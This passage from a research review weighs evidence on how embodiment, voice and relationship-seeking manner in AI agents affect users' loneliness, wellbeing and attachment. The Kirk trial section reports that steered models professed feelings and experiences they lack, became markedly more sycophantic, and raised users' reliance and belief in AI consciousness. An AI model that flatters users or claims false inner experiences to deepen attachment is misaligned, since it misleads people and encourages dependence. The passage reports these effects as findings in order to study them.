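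The comparison is even less informative about virtual humans. The agents that were not robots were mostly voice assistants and chatbots, which have no body. The meta-analysis included a 2015 study by Ring and colleagues of support agents for older adults at home, and cites it as evidence that an agent's facial expressions, gestures and gaze can strengthen the sense of companionship. But the study's results could not be pooled because it did not report group averages. At most one study of an agent with a body on a screen contributed to the loneliness figure.

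How people treat an agent may matter as much as what it looks like. Satake and colleagues describe a 2021 study of voice assistants in which people who were lonelier at the start more often greeted the device as they would a person. Those greetings predicted a later fall in loneliness. This could mean that treating a device as company relieves some loneliness. But the loneliest people had the most room to improve, so the same result could appear even if the greetings had no effect.

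A more recent trial in Japan did use random assignment. Older people living alone became less lonely and reported better wellbeing over four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo, according to Xiang and Kikuchi. Their summary omits what the comparison group received, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the robot.

### A person and a robot with the same script

In their own six-week experiment, Xiang and Kikuchi gave the human partners and the robot the same conversation plan. The robot, RoBoHoN, is 19.5 centimetres tall and used the language model GPT-4o to word its replies. The weekly conversations took place at a community centre and lasted five to ten minutes. In the last four weeks, participants described an everyday worry, and their human or robot partner either offered practical help, such as looking something up, or suggested a distraction, such as a cup of herbal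 tea.

Wellbeing rose in all four groups. Combining the two kinds of encouragement gives the following average changes, calculated from the participants' published scores.

| Partner | People | Emotional wellbeing (0 to 25) | Life satisfaction (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Robot | 10 | +2.8 | +2.1 |

The robot's lead in emotional wellbeing comes from one woman whose score rose by 10 points. Without her, the average gain with the robot is also 2.0. Groups this small cannot show that a robot is as good as a person. In a larger two-week experiment that the paper cites, with 296 first-year university students, loneliness and mood improved less with a supportive chatbot than with a human peer.

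All the participants in the six-week study had a conversation partner, so the cause of the general rise is unclear. Fifteen of the 18 said the conversations were one reason they felt different, but many also mentioned hobbies and community activities. The researchers recruited participants through local activity groups, and most lived with a spouse. Isolated people might gain more from a weekly conversation, or they might not attend.

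Talking may have helped participants by letting them voice worries that many said they had rarely or never shared, often because they did not want to be a burden. Several said that putting a worry into words had changed how they saw it. Those with the robot were more likely to say they felt at ease while doing so.

They also seem to have expected less of the robot. When the human partner suggested a distraction, participants at first rated the encouragement an average of 33 out of 100, rising to 61 by the final week. Their average rating for the same kind of suggestion from the robot rose from 70 to 87. Advice to have a cup of tea may sound dismissive from a person who has just heard about a problem, but acceptable from a small robot. The difference could also be due to chance.

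The researchers switched off all of the robot RoBoHoN's movements and left only the lights in its eyes, which were yellow during conversations. Six of the 10 people who talked to it said or implied that the lit eyes made it seem to be listening, so a simple visual cue was apparently enough to make people feel it was paying attention. The effect of the lights on wellbeing is unknown because no group had a robot with dark eyes.

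## The same help with and without a body: text, avatar and robot compared

The home trials of Laura and Sylvia could not show what a body contributes. Several recent experiments have examined this by offering the same help through text, voice, an avatar or a robot. Keeping the help the same is difficult because people talk differently to an agent they can see.

### Why the conversation has to stay the same

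A body can affect a user in two ways. The user may react to the face itself, for example by trusting the agent more. The user may also say more to an agent with a face and get a different answer as a result. An experiment that compares a chatbot with an avatar in free conversation measures the combined effect, which Hamada and Gu (2026) call the total effect in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*. The direct effect is the effect of the body when the conversation stays the same.

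Researchers can't reliably separate the two afterwards with statistics. Suppose they ask everyone how interesting the conversation was, then compare only people who gave the same rating. If a face makes conversations more interesting, a text user who answers 6 out of 7 is probably chattier or keener than an avatar user with the same rating. These subgroups therefore differ in ways that random assignment had evened out between the full groups.

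Hamada and Gu therefore recommend fixing the content in advance, for example by playing the same recorded speech to everyone. But a recording can't respond to the listener, so it is a poor substitute for a coach or companion. The total effect, including any differences in content, is also useful to a developer who is choosing between a text app and an avatar and wants to know which helps people more. If the avatar helps more, though, the developer can't be sure that its face is the reason.

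Deskmate, a tool that Hamada and Gu built, removes some of the other differences by adding an animated figure to a commercial voice AI without changing the voice or the way the AI generates replies. A study can show one group the figure with a moving mouth, another the same figure motionless, and a third no figure. The groups' conversations can still diverge, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the figure affects users.

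In *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), conversation topics differed between text, voice and avatar. In a single session, 92 American adults talked with an AI for about seven to ten minutes. For three of the four groups, the AI played the participant 30 years older. One of these groups typed, another heard the older self in a clone of their own voice, and the third also saw their artificially aged face speaking. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice. The same language model wrote all the replies, but the text conversations were mostly about careers (52.6%), while the voice and avatar conversations turned more to questions such as the meaning of life (31.1% and 26.0%).

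All three versions of the older self made people feel more connected to their future than the neutral voice did. The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the avatar had no measurable advantage, even as a first impression. But with 23 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only large differences, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more. The text and voice groups also saw a still portrait of their older selves, so the experiment compared a moving face with a still one.

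### Four avatars and a chatbot on environmental choices

In *Whale You Go Green*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran a much larger experiment at the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigning 576 American adults to six groups of 94 to 100. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale that described what climate change was doing to its home, a simulation of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a simulation of the actor Emma Watson, or an ordinary, unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Conversations lasted at least five minutes, and all five agents had the same facts about packaging.

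Before and after the conversation, participants did a simulated shopping task. They chose between two products in each of four categories: fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap. Both cost the same, but one had less packaging. Choosing that one earned a point, so scores ran from 0 to 4.

The table shows how far each group scored above or below the group that had no conversation, after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

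| Agent | Right after the conversation | About two months later | People who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | +0.49* | +0.66* | 50 of 97 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61* | +0.45 | 46 of 100 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48* | +0.29 | 48 of 94 |
| Ordinary woman | +0.40* | +0.26 | 46 of 95 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | 52 of 95 |

Right after the conversation, people who had talked to any of the four avatars also made more low-packaging choices than people who had used the text chatbot, and the avatars did not differ significantly from one another. Comparing the ordinary woman avatar with the chatbot is the fairest test of a body's effect, because neither had a special persona and both had parallel instructions. People who talked to the woman scored 0.40 points higher, or about two more low-packaging choices for every five people.

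Even this comparison changed three things at once. The woman had a face and a synthetic voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing. The face may have mattered least, because the avatars were still, stylised pictures with no expressions or gestures. People speak faster than they type, so five minutes of talking probably covered more about packaging than five minutes of typing.

What the two agents said also differed somewhat. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used software to label persuasive techniques in short stretches of each conversation. It found prompts to reflect in 84% of the chatbot's stretches and 72% of the woman's. Nobody checked the labels against human judgement, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that giving the agents parallel instructions did not keep the conversations the same.

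The avatars' effect was also narrow. Compared with the group that had no conversation, no group became more willing to donate to a climate cause, share climate information or support climate policies, and only the whale group's general attitudes to green consumption improved significantly more.

In an earlier meta-analysis of studies of interfaces with and without a visible agent, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) found larger effects on questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour such as task performance and memory. In the MIT experiment, by contrast, participants' choices changed more consistently than their attitudes. But nobody paid for or received the products, so the choices may have more in common with questionnaire answers than with real shopping.

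### What the two-month result can show

About two months later, 287 of the participants did the shopping task again. By then only the whale group scored significantly higher than the group with no conversation. The whale group also beat the text group by 0.71 points, but its lead of 0.33 over the average of the other avatars was not significant (p = 0.056), so the data don't establish that the whale's effect lasted while the others faded.

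In the table, the ordinary woman's estimated advantage over text is still about 0.3 points, compared with 0.4 at first, so the data don't show that it disappeared. But because so few people were left, the confidence interval for her group is wide, from −0.24 to 0.76. The immediate advantage of a voiced avatar is well supported in this task, while a lasting one is possible but unproven.

The whale group's result is also odd. Among those who returned, its average score rose from 2.86 right after the first conversation to 3.24 two months later, while the averages for the other three avatars fell slightly. A lasting first impression would not explain the rise. The researchers had offered another session with the same agent in between, which may explain it, but a software fault left them with usable records from only 142 people, so they could not tell how much that session contributed. The later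 scores therefore can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

Losing half the participants made the comparison less precise. At the start, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.41 between two groups. At the follow-up, the difference had to be 0.58 to have the same chance of being detected.

Dropout could also have biased the result. Random assignment could not ensure that the people who chose to return were alike across groups, even though return rates were similar (46% to 55%). If people who found the whale silly stayed away, while the group with no conversation lost people for unrelated reasons, the whale group would look better at the follow-up even if nobody had changed.

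Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn compared the returning groups on 29 characteristics recorded at the start and found no significant differences. They also gave more weight to returners who resembled the people who had left. For example, if only one in four people of a certain kind came back, each one who did would count about four times. This weighting corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured, and they did not measure whether people found the whale silly. Returners were also older, more agreeable and more conscientious than the people who left, so the result may not hold for a wider public.

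### Therapy exercises from a website, an avatar or a robot

*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) reports two small studies of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In the first, 39 students had three sessions within a week during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used a text website, the same website with a picture of an avatar, or NAO, a small humanoid robot that kept still. The students then rated how far they had done the exercises between sessions and how involved they felt with the website, avatar or robot that had guided them.

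| Average rating (1 to 6) | Text | Avatar | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first exercise | 1.62 | 2.23 | 3.85 |
| Did the second exercise | 1.77 | 3.08 | 5.08 |
| Alliance | 3.24 | 3.57 | 4.91 |

The robot did far better than the other two on every measure. The avatar beat text only on the second exercise, and its slightly higher alliance score was not a significant difference. The alliance questions came from a scale of social presence, so they did not measure agreement on tasks and goals. Loneliness fell slightly across the sample, from 3.41 to 2.97 out of 6, but the groups did not differ.

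However, students with the robot had to travel to it, while the others stayed at home. The trip itself may have led them to take the exercises more seriously. Because of this problem, Konijn and colleagues had everyone come to a laboratory for the second study. The 22 students had three half-hour sessions, either with NAO or with a laptop that showed a picture of NAO.

With travel equalised, the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they thought about or used what they had learned (p = 0.47). This makes the earlier gap less convincing, but it doesn't prove that travel explained it, because the second study used a different measure and had fewer people. Mood did not differ between the groups either.

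Konijn and colleagues still conclude that the robot improved adherence, because all 12 people in its group completed every session, while the laptop group completed 87% of theirs. Two of the 10 people in the laptop group dropped out after their first session, which accounts for all the missed sessions. The published p-value of 0.043 matches a test that treats the 66 planned sessions as independent, although each person accounts for three of them. Comparing the number of people who dropped out of each group instead gives a p-value of about 0.19 with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

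The better-supported finding is that students felt a stronger alliance with the robot. The second study used a proper alliance questionnaire and found a significant difference after each of the three sessions, so this was more than a first impression. But the robot's presence in the room may not be the only reason, because the robot also spoke, moved and had students take its hand when they finished an answer, while the laptop had only a picture.

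A physical body does not always make people feel closer to an agent. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) pooled 34 studies that compared robots in the same room as the user with robots that were not physically there, and found no significant difference in social presence or engagement. Results varied between studies, so a robot's physical presence may matter for some purposes, possibly including therapy.

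### Disclosure to a robot and a chatbot over two weeks

*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a body's effect can grow with use. For two weeks, 26 university students did daily CBT exercises where they lived. Fourteen used Blossom, a small robot with a grey crocheted cover, which read a language model's messages aloud and moved its head. The other 12 used a text chatbot with the same language model.

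Trained assistants read the transcripts and judged how intimate each of the students' replies was. They distinguished facts about oneself from opinions, judgements and emotions, which matter more for a close relationship.

| Share of students' replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intimate opinions, judgements or emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
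| Actively engaged with the exercise | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

The groups changed in significantly different ways on both measures, but there was no significant difference for personal facts. The robot's advantage in intimate replies grew from 7 to 30 percentage points, whereas a novelty effect should have started large and then shrunk.

The growth may come partly from the conversation itself. When a student confides a little more, the language model has more to respond to, and its reply may lead the student to confide more still. A small initial effect of the robot could build up this way over two weeks. An experiment with fixed content would prevent this buildup, so it might miss much of a body's effect in long-term use.

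Two weeks is a short time, and the analysis compared only the first and last days. The exercises were optional after day 8, so the last session may have come earlier for less enthusiastic students. The chatbot had no voice, and a voice without a robot might have had the same effect. Blossom doesn't look human, so the result is little evidence about the effects of human appearance. Kian and colleagues did not examine in this analysis whether the students who disclosed more felt better.

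### Voice without a face

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, compared a voice alone with a virtual human more lifelike than Blossom. Ten people with psychological training played a distressed first-year student and talked to an AI acting as a supportive peer. Each tried four versions for five to seven minutes, two with the virtual human and two with only a voice.

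On average, the ten participants rated the voice-only versions slightly higher than the virtual human for trust (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10), quality of conversation (7.5 against 7.0) and how well the agent addressed their concerns (8.15 against 7.2). Wen and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and with so few people they could easily be due to chance. At least one voice-only version used ChatGPT's voice mode, while another company's system presented the virtual human, so a preference for one voice system over the other may have affected the ratings. The study found no evidence that a face improved first impressions, and it can't show what would happen over weeks.

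An average may not be very informative, because the participants interviewed reacted differently. One said a friendly face made it easier to talk, while another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. A third liked having only a voice because it let them imagine someone they trusted.

### Realistic and cartoon figures

Earlier experiments on health assistants had produced mixed results. *Improving User Experience of Virtual Health Assistants* (Curtis, Bartel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 experiments that compared different designs. In 37 of them, people used the assistant for only one session, so most of this evidence concerns first impressions.

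Four experiments compared a realistic human figure with a cartoon one. One found that people responded better to the realistic figure on several measures, another found that they rated it lower on some personality traits, and two found no significant difference. The positive result came from a photorealistic figure, which is unexpected under the uncanny valley hypothesis. The review also included a comparison between an unfamiliar figure and one that looked like a health coach participants had just met. People rated the coach's lookalike lower on some measures, although the Purdue team later found that people trusted agents resembling someone they knew.

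In three experiments that compared an animated figure with text or speech alone, most of the differences were not significant, and a few favoured the version without a figure. The agent's manner seemed to matter more than whether it had a figure. In an experiment by Lisetti and colleagues, people preferred an expressive, empathetic avatar to a text assistant, but they preferred the text assistant to an avatar with a neutral expression and no empathetic dialogue. Nguyen and Masthoff also found that an avatar improved the experience only when the agent was empathetic.

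Curtis and colleagues suggest that a human-looking figure leads people to expect empathy, so they are disappointed when it shows none. This would fit the complaints about Sylvia's ill-timed advice. But Lisetti's empathetic avatar also had lines that the text assistant lacked, so people may have preferred it for what it said.

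## Month-long trials of a more human voice and manner

Most of the experiments that compared agents with and without a body lasted two weeks or less. Researchers have run longer and much larger trials on the agent's voice and conversational style. The two largest lasted about as long as the FitTrack trial of Laura and had roughly ten and twenty times as many participants, but none of their agents had a face.

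### Text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned people to type, to talk to a version with a neutral voice, or to talk to a version with a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the trial produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

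The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is excessive or hard to control. Neither the assigned voice nor the assigned kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four.

The trial was big enough for this result to be informative. With about 327 people using each voice or text version, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.22, close to the usual threshold for "small". A month with a more expressive voice therefore probably doesn't make the average person much lonelier or much less lonely. Comparisons between single combinations, such as personal topics in an expressive voice against personal topics in text, would reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 or more.

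### Why the amount of use is weaker evidence

People who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it problematically, whichever version they had. This became the study's best-known result, but it doesn't show that heavier use caused these problems, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not how long to use the chatbot.

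A chatbot that has no effect on loneliness can still look harmful, because people may use it more when they are having a bad month. Suppose 20 of 100 people in a trial have a bad month that raises their loneliness by one point. Fifteen of those 20 use the chatbot heavily, and so do 15 of the other 80. Loneliness then rises by an average of 0.5 points among the 30 heavy users and 0.07 among the 70 light users. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this gap, since the bad month came later. Comparing people randomly assigned to text or voice reduces the problem, because random assignment spreads the bad months roughly evenly between the two groups.

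The same problem affects a result in the first version of the paper, from March 2025. That version reported that voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, but that the advantage faded at high levels of use. Heavy users of voice and heavy users of text may have been different sorts of people. The revised version reports no significant effect of voice.

According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang also warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, and pointed out that the study had no group without a chatbot. The study therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT in any form made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

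### Adjusting how strongly a model seeks a relationship

The difference between a neutral and an expressive voice may have been too small to matter. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues changed the agent's manner much more in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

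They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings anyone can download and modify. Such a model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before choosing its next word. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples in which the same message had two replies, one warm and personal and the other cool and formal. They then had a computer search for a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the warm replies more likely when added partway through the model and the cool ones more likely when subtracted:

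adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ adjusts the model's manner. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, professes emotions, claims to have had experiences, and discloses more and more about its supposed self. At −1 it is formal and avoids suggesting any relationship with the user. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Writing "be warm" in the model's instructions would have been easier, but users can undo such instructions by asking for a different style. In simulations of users doing this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models at the strongest steering settings hardly shifted. In a separate test with 297 people, each increase in steering strength made the model seem more relationship-seeking without making it much less coherent.

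The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but the score rose steadily throughout. Some of the effects of a "relationship-seeking" manner may therefore come from flattery or agreement.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. They talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British government policy, and to use a model with or without a memory of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. This second group shows the effect of one session, but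 the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

### Liking the agent less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues borrowed from addiction research the distinction between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, and wanting, the drive to go back to it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps checking their phone after they've stopped enjoying it.

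The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
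| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

With each session, the warm models became less engaging by 0.17 points and the cold models became more engaging by 0.19 points, so the cold models' gain accounts for slightly more than half of the shrinking gap. A designer who tests two personalities for ten minutes would therefore overestimate the warmer one's advantage, partly because people need time to appreciate the colder one.

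Engagement and attachment were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley, though here the excess was in conversation rather than appearance. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, not far below the most engaging setting.

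The evidence on wanting is less clear. The researchers measured attachment mainly by how sad people were when the week's conversations ended, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. By then, the statement "my conversations with the AI are finished this week" meant that they were finished for good. People may have been sadder for that reason, and no more attached than before. This would not explain why people with warmer models were sadder on average, but it makes the upward trend hard to interpret.

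This kind of sadness reflects only separation distress. The researchers also asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. Reliance scores on these questions were 2.7 points higher for the relationship-seeking models. No measure covered whether the AI served as a secure base.

Like the FitTrack researchers, Kirk and colleagues recorded how people said goodbye. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend some unpaid time on a farewell conversation. After a month of use, 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group stayed. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model but also fairly common with the coldest, so the warm and cold settings did not differ significantly overall. Perhaps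 some people were being polite, or were curious how such a formal model would say goodbye. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

The intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of wanting. After accounting for what people had said before the trial, this intention was higher among those who had spent a month with a relationship-seeking model. The model's warmth made no significant difference among people who had met it only once. However, people may not act on their intentions. The FitTrack participants who most wanted to continue with Laura did not log in more often.

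Kirk and colleagues also found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of individual participants, which they call a sign of "dependency formation". They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional instead of political. The label is too strong, because someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and who was a little sadder in the last week would count, even if they had no difficulty stopping. The pattern might come before emotional dependence, but the trial did not follow people long enough to find out.

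### No lasting benefit to psychological health

People felt better, by 2.5 points out of 100, straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after a relationship-avoiding one. This benefit also shrank with use. At the end of the month, the model's relationship-seeking had made no difference to emotional health, which combined wellbeing, depression and anxiety (estimated effect 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and contact with other people, the estimated effect was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out even what researchers conventionally call a small effect, at least for the average participant.

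The topic mattered slightly more than the manner. Those who discussed their feelings and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. This doesn't mean that emotional conversations did harm, because the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one session (+0.01), while the political group was slightly better off (+0.09). (The published confidence interval for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably misprinted.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that people missed an opportunity by spending the time on their feelings. But the comparison with the single-session group was not randomised, and all these differences are tiny.

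The model's manner changed people's beliefs far more than their health. Those with a relationship-seeking model placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. This difference appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same. After a month, they were also more inclined to say that AI systems in general seem conscious (+11.0) and that they really are conscious (+4.9). A single session did not strengthen the belief that AI systems really are conscious, so repeated use of one agent may gradually change what people believe about AI systems in general.

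People in this trial clearly noticed when a model remembered past conversations, but memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Earlier work on health agents had treated such recall as critical to a relationship. Relationship-seeking models without memory also seemed to remember more than they did, so a warm manner may create some of the impression that memory is supposed to give. However, the conversations lasted only a few minutes, and forgetting may be more annoying to someone who depends on an agent to keep track of a health problem or a long project.

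### Five weeks of emotional conversations

A smaller, Microsoft-led study examined what happens when people start using ordinary chatbots for emotional support. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. Sixty kept using the internet and AI as usual. The other 89 each got an account with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi and agreed to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to it about topics such as stress, relationships and health, or trying to befriend it. They used text only.

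Attachment rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the group that carried on as usual. The AI's perceived empathy rose by 35% in the active group and 9% in the other. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, but the estimate for attachment was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 64 percentage points.

The percentages make the changes in participants' answers look larger than they were. The study measured attachment with a single statement rated from 1 to 5, so moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counts as a rise of 100%. At the end, 40% of the active group agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot. One of these participants, who felt that ChatGPT knew things about them that their close friends did not, cried when saying goodbye to it. The active group became more comfortable using AI for advice on personal problems, stress and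 health, but no more comfortable seeking companionship from it.

The study found no greater rise in dependence among active users than among the others (a difference of −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −11.7 to 10.3), but five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. A third of the active users said AI had become a primary source of emotional and mental health support, compared with 8% of the others. This was partly what the researchers had asked them to do, so it matters more whether they continued after the study.

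The groups also answered slightly different questions. Active users rated the chatbot they had been given, while the others rated AI in general, and people feel attached more easily to a particular agent than to a category. About a quarter of participants also dropped out, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot every day had more reason to leave the active group.

### People who are told to talk and people who choose to

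In all three trials, researchers told people to use an AI and paid them or gave them access. Someone who chooses to use a companion app may respond quite differently. In the survey before the Kirk trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The trial's averages therefore mostly describe people who had not chosen this kind of use. They are a good guide to what happens when a company makes a general chatbot warmer for everyone, but a poor guide to the effects on the most devoted users.

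*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examines this difference in a 28-day trial with the same nine combinations as the Fang trial. Software classified 43% of conversations as emotional support when the researchers assigned personal topics, but only about 10% when people could talk about anything, so much of the emotional conversation in trials that assign such topics happens only because the researchers asked for it. The paper concludes that this support is better only when people choose it, but that even unchosen support shifts their preferences. If so, trials that assign emotional conversations may underestimate the benefits for people who want them, and may also lead other people into a habit they would not otherwise have formed.

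Researchers can observe people who choose to use voice, but then they have no randomly assigned groups to compare. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), the companion to the Fang trial, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Such data can show how heavy users behave, but not how they would have felt without the voice mode.

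Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting existing users and asking some of them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with other people. This is causal evidence about people who had already chosen to use AI. It doesn't contradict the Fang trial, which compared different ways of using ChatGPT rather than use with non-use.

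The result probably has little to do with bonds, however. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Perhaps people who could no longer ask ChatGPT asked a colleague or a friend instead. Participants also knew what they were giving up, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The one-day group reduces this problem because its members also gave up AI, but giving it up for two weeks feels like a more serious sacrifice.

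Two shorter trials found no evidence that an assigned chatbot relieves loneliness. In the two-week experiment with 296 new university students, where a human peer helped more than a supportive chatbot, the chatbot also did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). A 21-day trial of an AI companion with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), also found no overall effect on loneliness.

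### How far a month of text or voice can take us

The month-long Kirk trial showed that first impressions mislead, since the warm model's advantage was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. People settled within a week on whether they saw the model as a tool or a friend, so a longer trial might not have changed that. But other trends were still under way when the trial ended, and nobody knows whether the warm models' appeal would have kept falling or levelled off.

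Month-long trials also involve little exposure. Twenty-one sessions of five to ten minutes total between 1 hour 45 minutes and 3 hours 30 minutes, which a person who talks to a companion for an hour a day passes by the fourth day. If the main risk is that agents take up time people would have spent with others, trials with a few minutes of use a day can hardly show it. Surveys have followed users for a year, including more than 2,000 people in a study that 404 Media describes and the Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), but they did not assign anyone to an agent.

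Voices have also improved since the Fang trial. Hamada and Gu note that GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so it copes with interruptions and the small sounds people make to show they are listening. Such a voice might affect users in ways that the 2025 versions did not, but no published month-long trial seems to have tested it.

None of these results can be applied directly to an agent with a face. The Fang trial varied only the voice and the topic, and the other two used text. A face adds cues that a voice lacks, such as gaze and smiles. In the two-week study of the crocheted robot Blossom, the gap between a physical agent and a text chatbot grew with use. A face could also change how much warmth people will accept. At the highest setting, Kirk's model produced claims of feelings and experiences that users apparently found excessive in text.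 The same claims might seem more natural, or more obviously false, coming from a virtual human who looks sad while making them.

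## Replika, bonds with a companion app and the changes that broke them

Users of Replika, a companion app from the American company Luka, have usually been looking for a relationship with a chatbot, unlike most participants in the month-long trials. Each user names and designs one AI character, which can be a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. Users type or talk to the character, which appears as a 3D figure, and the app keeps some details from earlier conversations. Torres, who interviewed 20 users, notes that the app can also show the figure in the user's own surroundings through augmented reality.

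In *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*, Marigold and Logel (2026) describe how Denise Marigold, who studies relationships, started using an AI companion. She bought a subscription, chose the figure of an attractive middle-aged man, named him Nate and chatted with him for a few weeks. She chose his appearance before their first chat, so the figure can shape a user's idea of the companion from the start.

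Estimates of Replika's user numbers differ widely. Singapore Management University cites the app's claimed total of more than 42 million, while *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* gives 2.5 million. The larger number probably includes everyone who has ever signed up.

### How a bond with Replika develops

Researchers often explain these bonds with social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by gradually telling each other more about themselves. For 12 weeks, Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 people who had used Replika for eight weeks or less, surveying them every two weeks and interviewing them every four. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recount in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the participants' relationships with Replika formed gradually, much as the theory describes for people. Their conversations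 with Replika covered ten kinds of topic, including feelings, daily routines, philosophy and getting to know the chatbot.

In *Beyond Human Bonds*, Dogruel (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users and also found that their relationships with it developed in stages like those of human relationships, with self-disclosure deepening intimacy. But users got emotional support without expecting to give any in return. They noticed that Replika forgot things, though this did little to hinder the relationship. That fits the Kirk trial, in which giving a model memory of earlier conversations did not make it more likeable.

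Interviews like these leave out people who tried the app and lost interest. Croes and Antheunis had 118 people get acquainted with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over seven short conversations. The participants liked it and confided in it less over time, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. Mitsuku was worse at conversation than today's companions, but the participants also had not sought out a companion. The stages may describe people for whom the relationship works, not everyone who downloads the app.

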